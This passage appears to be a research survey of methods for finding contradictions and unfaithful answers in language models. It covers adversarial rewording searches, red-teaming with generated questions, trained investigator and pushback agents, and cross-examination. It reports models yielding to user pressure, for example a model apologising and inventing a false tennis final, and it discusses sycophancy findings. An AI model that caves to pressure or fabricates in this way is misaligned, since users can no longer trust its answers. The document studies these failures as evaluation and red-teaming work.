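The value is 1 only if the original question q and the rewording q′ entail each other. Both directions are needed because an answer about all of a company's subsidiaries also answers a question about its subsidiaries in France, but not the reverse. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, decides whether the questions are equivalent and is instructed to reject rewordings that add irrelevant information, assume extra knowledge or ask for different details. A rewording that fails this test cannot count as a success. Two people checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with them fairly well, though far from perfectly.

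For commercial models, the team assumed that an attacker sees only the answers, not their probabilities. SECA needs a score to maximize, so the team replaced the log-probability with a score from a second judge. This judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether the passages support its claims and whether it contradicts them or invents details. In the final count, a reply that fails any criterion is unfaithful. The team also adapted another search, PAIR, in which a model rewrites the question after receiving the last attempt's score. That score is R = H − λ(1 − Eq), where H is the judge's score for unfaithfulness, Eq is the result of the equivalence test, and λ is large enough that changing the question's meaning never raises R.

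The table gives the searched rates from the adapted SECA. The rates cover only questions that a model first answered faithfully, and each rate is the share of those questions for which the search found an equivalent wording that the model answered unfaithfully.

| Target model | General topics (ANAH-v2) | Financial filings (FailSafeQA) | Deliberately false passages (FaithEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
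| GPT-5-chat | 10% | 16% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 14% | 16% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22% | 25% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24% | 25% | 70% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40% | 51% | 57% |

These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report using 100 questions per dataset, but every accuracy they give for these five models is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 questions.

They had the models always choose the most probable next word, and they attribute any difference in the answers to the wording. That setting removes most resampling noise, but Thinking Machines showed that some remains. Rerunning the original questions, as in the SECA experiment, would have shown how much.

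The dataset makes more difference than the model for four of the five. ANAH-v2 has short passages and fairly easy questions, while the filings in FailSafeQA are long and full of tables. FaithEval uses passages that contradict common knowledge, and the model is supposed to follow them anyway. The model can therefore answer from the passage or from memory, and a rewording may only have to switch it from one to the other.

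In one example, a passage describes a tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious, and MiniMax-M2.1 first repeated this. When the question was reworded to ask for a "modern biological classification", the model correctly called the disease a transmissible cancer. The two answers conflict, but the model may have understood the first question as one about the passage and the second as one about biology. The high rates on FaithEval are therefore weaker evidence of conflicting beliefs than the lower rates on the other two datasets.

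The number of failures found also depends on the search method. The adapted SECA found more failures than PAIR in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and fewer in the other four. The lowest rate in the table is 10%, which the adapted SECA found for GPT-5-chat on general topics, but PAIR found failures on 24% of the same questions. A team that had run only the adapted SECA could easily have called GPT-5-chat the most consistent of the five models.

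#### Failures in which the model declined to answer

Some of the failures are replies in which the model gave no answer. MiniMax-M2.1 correctly named the Yangsan Fault as the initial suspected cause of an earthquake in South Korea. When the question asked instead for the "leading theory", it replied that it could not answer from the passages. (The passage says that investigators first suspected one fault and later named another, so the two questions may not even have the same answer.)

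Sharma and colleagues classified the failures from each search. In both searches on commercial models, the model abstained (refused, hedged or claimed to lack information) in 23% of failures. Invalid inferences were more common, at 29% for the adapted SECA and 36% for PAIR. A failure could belong to several categories or to none. On the open models, abstentions made up 56% of failures for the version of SECA that used probabilities, but that search favoured abstentions because it maximised the probability of the phrase "Unable to answer".

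Whether an abstention counts as a contradiction depends on the rule. The model gave inconsistent responses about whether the passages contain an answer, and a check that requires the same answer to both wordings counts that as a violation. But the model did not assert two incompatible things about the earthquake. Counting only conflicting assertions would remove nearly a quarter of the failures found in the commercial models.

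### Reasoning models

Both teams left models that reason before answering largely untested. SECA uses the probability that the answer letter comes next, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before that letter. Liang and colleagues name this as the obstacle and say the objective would need redefining. Sharma and colleagues describe their targets as smaller, non-reasoning models, and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

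A search that looks only at final answers avoids this problem. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes one for mathematics problems. One model rewrites the problem, the target model solves it, and a verifier checks whether the core meaning is unchanged and whether the answer is wrong. The rewriter receives the verdict and tries again. The search runs five of these conversations in parallel, with up to three rewrites each, and stops them all at the first success, so it tries at most 15 rewrites per problem.

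Their standard for unchanged meaning is looser than SECA's, since a variant may contain irrelevant details. In one example, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The rewriter adds a $10 vase to his purchase and tells the solver to ignore it. The correct total for the glasses is still $64, so the consistency rule requires the same answer to both versions. Llama-3-8B calculated $64 but then added the price of the vase. The variant therefore tests resistance to distraction as well as to rewording.

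Hou and colleagues ran the search on problems from AIME 2025, a hard American school competition, using GPT-5 as both rewriter and verifier. The search led Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large open reasoning model from 2025, to wrong answers on 23% of the problems it had first solved. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller reasoning model, the figure was 50%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the 23% is about 6 problems out of 26.

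Some of these errors might have appeared without any rewriting. Hou and colleagues tested that possibility on easier problems, with a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They gave it the original problem as many times as the search had called it:

| Problem set | Failed when the original was repeated | Failed under search |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 39% | 62% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 42% | 63% |

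Repetition alone thus produces a failure rate about two-thirds as high as the search did. When the team ran the model five more times on each successful variant, it solved them on 54% of tries for GSM8K and 46% for MATH-500, so many of the variants had lowered its chance of success without making it fail reliably. Some failures may also have been unfinished answers. On these easier sets, the team cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and a reasoning model can use that many before it reaches a result. A variant that only lengthens the reasoning could then look like a contradiction. This is less of a concern for the AIME problems, where the limit was 32,768 tokens.

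*REALISTA* (May 2026), a successor to SECA, searches over blends of rewordings instead. It first collects valid rewordings of a question and represents each as a direction in the space of numbers that a model uses internally for text. It then adjusts a blend of these directions and turns the blend back into a question. Because a blend can lie between the collected rewordings, the search can reach wordings that no proposer wrote. Earlier methods that searched this space freely often produced text that wasn't a valid rewording.

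*REALISTA* succeeded against large reasoning models that answered in their own words, where earlier searches with realistic rewordings had failed. A low searched inconsistency rate from one of those earlier searches would therefore have been poor evidence that a reasoning model was consistent.

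## How are contradictions found across related questions and model-written tests?

SECA rewords a question without changing its meaning, so it can find only contradictions between answers to different wordings of the same question. A model might say that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 however the question is worded, and still say that ships were using the canal when the American Civil War ended in 1865. To find that contradiction, a search has to generate a different question whose answer depends on the answer to the first.

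Nobody can list all such questions in advance, so researchers have language models write them. Some have a model write many tests and keep those that the target model fails. Some show the model earlier failures so it can write more tests like them, and others train a model to write inputs that produce a chosen answer. In much of this work, researchers were looking for offensive or false answers, so the methods need some changes to measure inconsistency.

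### Writing many tests and keeping the failures

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted Gopher itself with "List of questions to ask someone: 1." and collected half a million different questions. The chatbot answered each one, and a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive replies flagged 3.7% of the answers.

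The question writer never saw the chatbot's answers, so 3.7% is a typical rate over the questions Gopher tends to write. Perez and colleagues then trained the question writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the chatbot's answer was offensive. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?", so the extra failures were mostly repeats of one weakness. A penalty for straying too far from the original model kept the questions more varied but led to fewer failures.

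To find contradictions in this way, a tester would replace the offensiveness classifier with a consistency check and have the model write sets of related questions. Paleka and colleagues built their forecasting questions in much the same way but did not select for failure. The check has to be very accurate at this scale, because wrongly flagging 1% of half a million good answers would produce 5,000 false positives.

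### Learning from earlier failures

Forecasting questions are also the starting point for Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*. They used the conditional-probability check. Let a, b and c be the target model's probabilities for A, for B given A and for both, so that c should equal ab. The violation score is

v = |ab − c| / √(D + β), where D = ab[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] + c(1 − c)

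and β is a small constant. A model that answers 50%, 40% and 30% is ten points off and scores 0.18. A model that answers 10%, 10% and 11% is also ten points off, but it scores 0.32, because the denominator is smaller when the probabilities are close to zero.

The search, which they call task elicitation, has five steps.

1. The target model answers 100 sets of questions from Paleka and colleagues' collection. The team takes five forecasts per question to reduce resampling noise.
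2. A second model, the profiler, receives the ten sets with the worst scores. It looks for flaws in the target's reasoning, picks topics that might cause similar failures and writes new questions about them.
3. The target answers these, and the profiler uses the results to choose more topics. This continues until 30 sets have scored above 0.30.
4. The profiler writes 30 more sets that resemble the successful ones.
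5. A language model groups the questions and gives each group a short description, such as "Quantum and AGI".

When DeepSeek-R1 replaced Llama-3.1-70B as profiler, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 for GPT-4o and from 0.37 to 0.71 for Llama-3.1-70B. If a model answers 50% and 40% to the first two questions, a score of 0.62 means it puts the chance of both events either at about 57%, which is higher than the chance of A alone, or close to zero. These averages do not measure how often the models contradict themselves, because half of the sets had to score above 0.30 to be included.

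Unlike a single rate, the descriptions show where the contradictions occur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overestimated the connection between progress in quantum computing and the arrival of artificial general intelligence. But the profiler chose the topics, so a long list of failures about technology may partly reflect what the profiler tends to write about.

The multiplication rule applies only if the three questions are about the same A and B. One generated question asked whether misinformation on social media would fall by more than 15% by 2030, "given that Facebook implements a fact-checking mechanism". The question gave no definition or date for the mechanism. If the target model interprets this condition differently in the question about both events, its probabilities don't have to satisfy the rule.

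Brown and colleagues used judge models to screen the questions. For forecasting, they list Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1 as the judges. The same two models wrote the questions, and a model that writes an ambiguous question may well approve it too. For legal questions, they used a separate judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose instructions allowed questions with "minor factual errors".

### Training a model to produce a chosen answer

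Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an investigator model that reads a description of a desired answer and writes a prompt intended to make a target model give it. Training the investigator takes a lot of computation, but it can then write prompts for new answers without a new search for each one.

They first collected ordinary prompts with the target's responses and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. Then they had it write several prompts for each desired response and trained it to favour those that made the response most likely. It tended to settle on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence, so in later rounds they penalised prompts that earlier versions would have written. Overall, the training aims to maximise

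E[log p(y | x)] + β₁H − β₂C,

where p(y | x) is the probability that the target gives the desired response y to the prompt x. H measures how varied the investigator's prompts are, C measures how unnatural they look to a language model, and the two βs set the weight of each.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B support 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They succeeded for 85% of the answers with 25 prompts per answer, and for 93% with 75 prompts from three versions of the investigator. Llama-3.1-8B also judged whether its own responses supported the wrong answers.

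One of the misconceptions was that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. The investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and Llama replied that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. Llama has contradicted itself if it denies that red angers bulls when asked directly, but if it repeats the misconception, it is wrong but consistent. The 85% includes both cases, so it doesn't measure how often Llama contradicts itself.

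In some of the successes, the target does not clearly assert the claim. To get support for the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of someone who had just been bitten, and Llama continued the story. Continuing a story does not show that the model endorses the claim. A consistency test would also need the target's answer to the direct question and some way to exclude fiction.

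### Maximising the violation of a logical rule

In *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, Minervini and Riedel (2018) searched directly for contradictions. Their models, which predate chatbots, take two sentences and give the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. These relations obey rules of logic. For example, if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first.

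Each rule says that if one statement (the body) is true, another (the head) must be true as well. A model that obeys the rule should therefore give the head at least as high a probability as the body. For a set of sentences S, Minervini and Riedel define the inconsistency loss as

J(S) = max(0, p(body) − p(head)).

For the symmetry of contradiction this becomes

J(s₁, s₂) = max(0, p(con | s₁, s₂) − p(con | s₂, s₁)),

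where p(con | s₁, s₂) is the model's probability that s₁ contradicts s₂. If the body has two parts, as in "s₁ entails s₂ and s₂ entails s₃", they use the lower of the two probabilities. The search then tries to solve this problem:

maximise J(S), subject to perplexity(S) ≤ τ.

Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the sentences lower probability, and the limit τ excludes most gibberish. The search starts from existing sentences and raises J by changing a word, removing a phrase or inserting a phrase from another sentence.

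One search found the sentences "A dog is swimming outside" and "A dog swims in the water". In that order, a model called DAM gave contradiction a probability of 0.99. In the reverse order, it gave contradiction almost no probability and another relation 0.78. J is 0.99 − 0.00 = 0.99, up from 0.00 before the edit. The sentences don't contradict each other, but a tester can see that DAM is wrong about one of the two orders without knowing that.

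The rule holds for any two sentences, so this search doesn't need an equivalence checker. Another violation it found involves a sentence about a school dog hosting an event. We may learn little from that sentence about how the model handles ordinary text, but the model still violates the rule.

Minervini and Riedel also measured typical rates by reversing sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset for this task. When DAM classified a pair as a contradiction, it failed to classify the reversed pair as one 16.7% of the time. Across the three models, this rate ranged from 9.8% to 46.2%. They give examples for the edited sentences but no comparable rate, so their paper doesn't show how large the gap is between typical and searched inconsistency.

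They did search the existing test pairs, ranking them by J. The dataset already had correct labels for the pairs in their original order, and they labelled the reversals of the worst pairs by hand. DAM classified 47.4% of its 100 worst pairs and their reversals correctly, compared with 86.3% of the normal test set. When a model violates the symmetry rule on a pair, it must have misclassified the pair, its reversal or both, so its accuracy on such pairs cannot exceed 50%. DAM's result is consistent with one error in nearly every pair. Another model, ESIM, classified 72.4% of the same examples correctly, which means that many of the contradictions were specific to DAM.

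The models are obsolete, but computing the objective requires only probabilities, which a current model can state in words. Brown and colleagues' violation score plays the same role in their search as J does here.

### Cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses questioning to detict false claims, modeled on a lawyer's cross-examination of a witness rather than a list of logical rules. One language model, the examinee, makes a claim. Another, the examiner, asks questions about it, reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before deciding whether the claim is correct. The same model can fill both roles, with different instructions.

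In one examination, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus is, and whether Hera is connected with marriage. The examinee now named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and Hera as a goddess of marriage. The examiner asked for more about Hymenaeus and then rejected the claim.

Examiners asked six or seven questions on average. In a sample of 96 examinations, about 60% included a paraphrase of the original question, but many questions asked about related facts that a search over paraphrases would not cover. For example, one examiner tested the claim that Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* by asking for the children's birth order and ages, and then for the second name on the list.

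Cohen and colleagues had the 2023 version of ChatGPT examine its own claims three times and took a majority vote. This method rejected 76% to 84% of the false claims, depending on the dataset, and 82% to 87% of the claims it rejected were false. When they instead asked ChatGPT "Are you sure?", it withdrew only 18% to 36% of its false claims.

The follow-up questions may have contributed less than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They report that GPT-3 caught 6% to 10% fewer of its false claims without follow-ups, but they compare this with a majority vote over three examinations that included them. GPT-3 caught 65% to 70% of the false claims in a single examination with follow-ups and 65% to 71% in examinations without them. Most of the gain could therefore have come from examining each claim three times.

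Cross-examination fails when a model's errors are consistent with each other. In about 80% of the sampled cases where an examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked for the number, it repeated eight and added that three edges meet at each vertex. Those answers describe a cube, and they imply 12 edges, which is also the correct number for an octahedron. A question about faces could have exposed the error, because an octahedron has eight faces and vertices minus edges plus faces must equal 2, but 8 − 12 + 8 = 4.

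A rejected claim is also not always a contradiction, because Cohen and colleagues counted claims as rejected when examiners reached no clear verdict, which happened for 9% to 15% of claims. The examinee could see the earlier questions and answers, so asking each question in a separate session might reveal more contradictions.

### Pushback from the user

A tester can also try to make a model change its answer by disputing it. University of Arizona News describes such an experiment in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026). Researchers repeated false statements or argued with increasing force in long conversations with seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics.

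When a model changes its answer after a user pushes back, the two answers conflict and at least one is wrong. But the user's objection may have given the model a reason to change. A person who is fairly sure of a date may reasonably give it up when someone else claims to have looked it up. A model may also have learned in training to agree with users, in which case the change reflects that tendency to agree more than what the model would otherwise answer. Pushback can improve answers too. Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when the researchers gave them a second opportunity.

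Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again. Deference alone doesn't explain this well, because the pressure was always in the same direction. Resampling noise might explain it. The result for DeepSeek-R1, which was the easiest to persuade, is hard to interpret because many of its replies were sarcastic and the researchers could not reliably tell whether it was agreeing.

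Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to search for effective pushback. They started with 73 factual or common-sense questions that already had correct answers. Qwen3-4B wrote the user's replies and earned a reward when the target model said that it had made a mistake. Against four newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3, a fixed set of challenges from 2024 succeeded 0% to 1.4% of the time, while the trained model succeeded 18% to 52% after a few thousand calls to each target. These rates may not carry over to other questions, because the model was trained on the same 73.

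In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly said that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open, and repeated this when first challenged. The simulated user then accused it of lying, claimed that the official website named Alexander Zverev and demanded an apology. Qwen3-8B apologised and made up a final in which Zverev beat Djokovic. The reward depended on the model admitting error, so the training favoured whatever produced apologies. A tester could check whether the model's answer had really changed by starting a new session and asking who won, without the accusation.

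Training that changes a model's tone can also change how often it defers to users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, models trained to sound warmer had higher error rates than the originals, by about 7 percentage points on plain questions and 11 when the user also stated a wrong belief. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) concluded in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* that reasoning before answering does not automatically make a model robust.

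### Reach and guarantees

The methods differ in which contradictions they can reach and in what guarantees that conflicting answers are really inconsistent.

| Method | Source | What it can reach | What guarantees the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate and filter | Perez and colleagues | Whatever the question writer tends to write | Nothing, until a tester adds a consistency check |
| Task elicitation | Brown and colleagues | Topics related to known failures | Probability theory, if the profiler wrote the questions correctly |
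| Investigator | Li and colleagues | Many kinds of prompt for one chosen answer | Nothing, since the method examines only one answer |
| Rule violation | Minervini and Riedel | Small edits to existing sentences | Logic, for any sentences |
| Cross-examination | Cohen and colleagues | Any question that bears on a claim | The examiner's judgement |
| Trained pushback | Huang and colleagues | Retractions under pressure | The question stays the same, but the user adds new claims |

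The guarantee is strongest when the rule is fixed and the search varies only its inputs. Cross-examination can find connections for which nobody has written a rule, such as the one between birth order and ages, but a model has to judge in every case whether the answers conflict. A tester could get some of both advantages by having a model choose the events A and B and a simple program build the three probability questions from templates. The combined questions would then be correct by construction, so a checker would only have to look for ambiguity in A and B.

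Searching over new questions also makes it harder to state a searched rate, which is a share of starting questions, such as the 347 in SECA. Task elicitation has no such list because the profiler can always move to another topic, and with enough attempts it might find its 30 violations in almost any model. Brown and colleagues say that about 50 successful questions take roughly a million input tokens. To compare two models fairly, a tester would have to give the profiler the same number of attempts against each and report how many succeeded.

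## How much more does directed search find than random sampling?

In the best-matched tests on language models, a directed search finds roughly two to five times as many failures as random sampling with the same number of tries. In chess, the ratio ranges from less than one to about forty, depending mostly on how large a difference counts as a failure. The chess figures come from a 2023 paper by Fluri and colleagues, which also compares random and directed tests in law.

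### Chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that plays far better than people do. It scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) after looking ahead through a set number of continuations, called search nodes. This look-ahead is separate from the search for contradictions. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.75 between two scores changes the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points.

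The orientation of a chessboard matters only because pawns advance in one direction and castling requires the king and a rook to be on their original squares. Without pawns or castling, rotating the board by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or mirroring it across either axis or either diagonal, doesn't change the result under best play. But in one such position, a rotation raised Leela's estimate of White's winning chances from 1% to 71%.

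Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 at random, giving both players the same four pieces. They applied all seven transformations and recorded the largest difference in score. At 400 search nodes, 19.1% of the positions had a difference above 0.05 and 0.02% had one above 0.75.

They also ran three checks on 400,000 positions from master games. Swapping the two players' positions changed the score by more than 0.05 only 0.4% of the time. Playing Leela's recommended move changed the score by more than 0.05 in 19.7% of positions, although it should not change the score much either. In one of them, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning before its recommended rook move and 0% after it. A forced move, where the player has only one legal option, changed the score by more than 0.05 7.1% of the time.

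More look-ahead made these contradictions rarer. For recommended moves, increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut the share of differences above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.03%. At that rate, a random tester would need to check more than 3,000 positions, on average, to find one. Stockfish, another leading chess program, showed the same effect with its older, hand-written scoring method. Its differences exceeded 0.25 on 12.4% of the pawnless positions when it used far less look-ahead than it needed to match Leela's strength, and on 1.2% when it used enough.

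The directed search is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of boards over many generations. It rates each board by how much Leela's score changes when the board is rotated by 180 degrees. It then makes new boards from old ones, favouring those with large differences. It may move a piece to an empty square, play a legal move without a capture, change whose turn it is, rotate or mirror the board, or replace one type of piece with another for both players. It can also cross two boards, for example by exchanging the two knights on one for the two bishops on the other. The search requires only Leela's scores, not access to its internal workings.

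The first version of the paper and the October 2023 revision give different results for this comparison. Both versions report results for Leela at 1,600 search nodes, as shares of the boards tested.

| Difference in score | First version, random | First version, directed | October 2023, random | October 2023, directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 3.7% | 9.3% | 15.0% | 8.9% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
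| Above 0.75 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

In the revised figures, the directed search found nine times as many differences above 0.75 as random sampling, but fewer above 0.05. The algorithm is rewarded for finding larger differences, so it may breed many boards from a few extreme ones and miss the many ordinary boards with small differences. The ratio also depended strongly on the threshold in the first version, where it was 2.5 at 0.05 and 40 at 0.5, although there the search raised the rate at every threshold.

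The fall from 15.0% to 8.9% may only reflect a difference between the two tests. The random test, as Fluri and colleagues describe it, takes the largest difference over seven transformations, while the search optimises only the 180-degree rotation, so the random test has more chances to exceed 0.05. The 15.0% is also close to the 19.1% that the seven-way test gave at 400 nodes, whereas the 3.7% in the first version looks more like the result of a single rotation. If this guess is right, the first version is the fairer comparison, and the fall is weak evidence about the effect of the search.

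The ratio of nine is rough. Each method tested 50,000 boards, so 0.01% is about five boards and 0.09% is about 45. Rounding alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about six to nineteen. Some of the 45 boards may also be closely related, since the algorithm makes new boards by altering successful ones. A tester would have to group related boards before counting Leela's separate weaknesses. Randomness in Leela's own scores matters much less, because the team ran it in a nearly deterministic mode.

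These percentages also count boards rather than starting points, so they are not searched rates. If a search used all its tries on one family of boards where failures are common, a high share of its boards could fail even though it succeeded from very few starting points.

### Legal judgments

The legal experiment used a BERT classifier that predicts from the facts of a case whether there was a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The classifier was right on 81.6% of test cases. BERT models are small and don't generate text, so the experiment's result may not carry over to chat models.

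Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase facts from 500 cases, one fact at a time, then checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. In the random version, they chose ten facts from each case and made three paraphrases of each fact. The classifier was very consistent, and its decision flipped only when its original probability was close to 50%.

The directed version used attention weights from one of the classifier's last layers, which determine how much each fact contributes to the decision. The team paraphrased only the fact with the largest weight, again three times. This flipped the decision in 50% of the cases where the classifier had predicted no violation, and in 7% of the cases where it had predicted one. The classifier leans towards predicting violations, which would explain why the flips mostly go that way.

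The directed version uses attention weights to choose which fact to reword, and the result of one paraphrase doesn't influence the next, so this isn't a step-by-step search. Choosing the right fact still made a large difference, because rewording a fact that the classifier nearly ignores can hardly change its decision. The directed version had only three tries per case, while the random version had thirty, so counting cases with at least one flip would have favoured the random version.

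A second legal experiment had no directed version. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail, and then decided again for ten invented variants of each, five with a worse criminal record and five with a better one. A worse record should not make bail more likely. With random word choice switched off, the model broke this rule for 78 suspects, or 5%. Most of these cases involved an answer of "undecided", and only ten were reversals between yes and no. The 5% is an any-of-n rate, because a suspect was counted if any one of the ten variants broke the rule.

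### Forecasts

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues measured how often two models from early 2023 contradicted themselves on a fixed set of questions, with no directed search. Each model answered every question several times, and the team used the median answer. The table gives the share of question sets with a violation score above 0.2.

| Check | Question sets | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
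| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase (four wordings) | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity (five years) | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the Bayes' rule check, the model gives the chance of A, of B, of A given B and of B given A. One set asks about a Republican winning the presidency in 2024 and about the party winning the popular vote. The answers must satisfy

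P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A),

because both sides equal the chance that both events happen.

GPT-4 improved greatly on the first three checks but only slightly on the Bayes' rule check. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing failures after models pass the simple ones. But the threshold is also stricter for Bayes' rule. For negation, a score of 0.2 means that the two probabilities add up to 20 points more or less than 100%. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 4 points exceeds 0.2. If one side comes to 30% and the other to 25%, the score is 0.22, which counts as a strong violation.

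Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation errors were misreadings. The model overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly about the negated event and then gave the probability of the original one. The answers do contradict each other, but the contradictions reflect how the model reads questions more than how it forecasts events.

The team then tried to make the models more consistent by changing the prompt. One prompt told the model to write the opposite question first and make sure the two probabilities added to one. With word choice at its least random setting, GPT-4's negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and its Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the same prompt helped with negation and Bayes' rule but made paraphrase worse. Another prompt told the model to restate each question in a short standard form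 before answering. It did not help even with paraphrase, where GPT-4's violations rose from 12.5% to 14.4%. The samples are small, and a ten-point change on Bayes' rule is only five sets of questions. Still, these results don't suggest that a prompt for one kind of consistency reliably improves the others.

This also affects any comparison with a search. A developer could add the negation prompt and report 2.9% on the fixed negation set, even though there would be at least as much inconsistency as before for a search over Bayes' rule to find.

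### What a fair comparison needs

To measure how much the guidance contributes, a tester has to change only the guidance. The random and directed versions need the same rule, starting questions, number of model calls and checker.

The rule includes the threshold and the number of chances each item gets. The chess comparison may fail on this point if one method had seven transformations per board and the other had one. The same number of boards would then also require different numbers of evaluations, with eight per board for the first method (the original and seven transformations) and two for the second (the original and one rotation).

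Starting questions matter because models contradict themselves more on some subjects than on others. If the search can move to harder topics, part of its advantage comes from the topics. A tester may want that, but then random sampling should be allowed to draw from the same topics.

A search over rewordings calls a proposer, a target model and a checker, and a tester comparing it with random sampling should report the three counts separately. Liang and colleagues check only the rewordings that raised the score, so a random version with the same number of calls to the target would need many more calls to the checker. Both methods should also use the same proposer model with the same instructions. Otherwise, a tester could credit the search's guidance for a gain that came from better-written rewordings.

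The checker's accuracy matters because a search tends to find paraphrases that were wrongly accepted as equivalent. Faghih and colleagues had people review about 1,250 paraphrase pairs that a single model, GPT-4.1-mini, had accepted. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, people agreed with 92.4% of these judgments. Requiring a second model to accept each pair raised agreement to about 97.7%. The team's conclusions about fixed paraphrases held under the stricter filter. A search is more vulnerable to checking errors, because it can find many bad pairs even when only a few in a hundred are bad.

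The table applies these conditions to the experiments that have some kind of unguided baseline.

| Experiment | Same rule? | Same starting questions? | Same number of calls? | Same checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues, chess | Doubtful | Same kind of boards | Same number of boards | None needed |
| Fluri and colleagues, law | Yes | Yes | No, 30 random tests and 3 directed | Yes, by hand |
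| Liang and colleagues, SECA | No, the baseline repeats the original wording | Yes | No, the search itself takes extra calls | Baseline needs none |
| Hou and colleagues, mathematics | No, the baseline repeats the original problem | Yes | Yes | Baseline needs none |
| Perez and colleagues, offensive replies | Yes | No fixed list | No, training takes extra calls | Yes |
| Brown and colleagues, task elicitation | Yes | No, the profiler picks new topics | No | No, new questions get their own judges |
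| Huang, Zhang and colleagues, pushback | Yes | Yes | No, training takes extra calls | None needed, the question stays the same |

None of these meets all four conditions. The table omits Sharma and colleagues because they compare one search with another, and Minervini and Riedel because they report no rate for their edited sentences.

The most common gap is the lack of random rewordings. Repeating the original wording, as two of the teams did, can't separate the effect of guided rewording from that of rewording in general. A fairly simple experiment would test this for SECA. The proposer would write 270 rewordings of each question without receiving any scores, the same checker would remove those that change the meaning, and the target model would answer the rest. If this produced nearly as many contradictions as the guided search, most of SECA's success would come from trying many wordings,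 not from the guidance.

### Matched comparisons from 2026

Newer tests on language models come closer to meeting the conditions, though they count errors instead of contradictions. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tests assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. A planner uses the results so far to choose what to ask about next. The random version makes these choices at random but is otherwise the same. Both versions have a limit of 200 questions and use the same automatic evaluator, which counts an answer as a failure if it scores low on faithfulness to the transcript or on completeness.

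Over five transcripts and three trials, 7.1% of the planned questions exposed a failure, compared with 2.9% of the random ones, or about 14 failures against six per 200 questions. These rates varied by 1.9 and 0.9 percentage points respectively, so the ratio of 2.5 is uncertain, but the difference is statistically significant. Planned and random questions exposed equally few failures in the first round, which suggests that the advantage of planning came from learning as the test went on. Planning also used fewer tokens per failure found, 2.14 million compared with 5.27 million.

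Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a method from Google DeepMind, predict where a model will fail before asking it anything. They fit a statistical model to the results of other language models, on the assumption that models tend to fail on similar questions. For a new question x, it gives an expected error μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The search looks for questions where

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ,

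where λ is the error that counts as a failure and β sets how much the search favours questions it knows little about. A language model then writes new questions, using known hard ones as examples. It picks a topic first, so that it does not keep producing variations on one failure. This found two to five times as many failures as other ways of generating questions with a language model, including random generation with the same question writer. Mistakes by the question writer could inflate the failure rates, since a flawed question can make a good answer look wrong.

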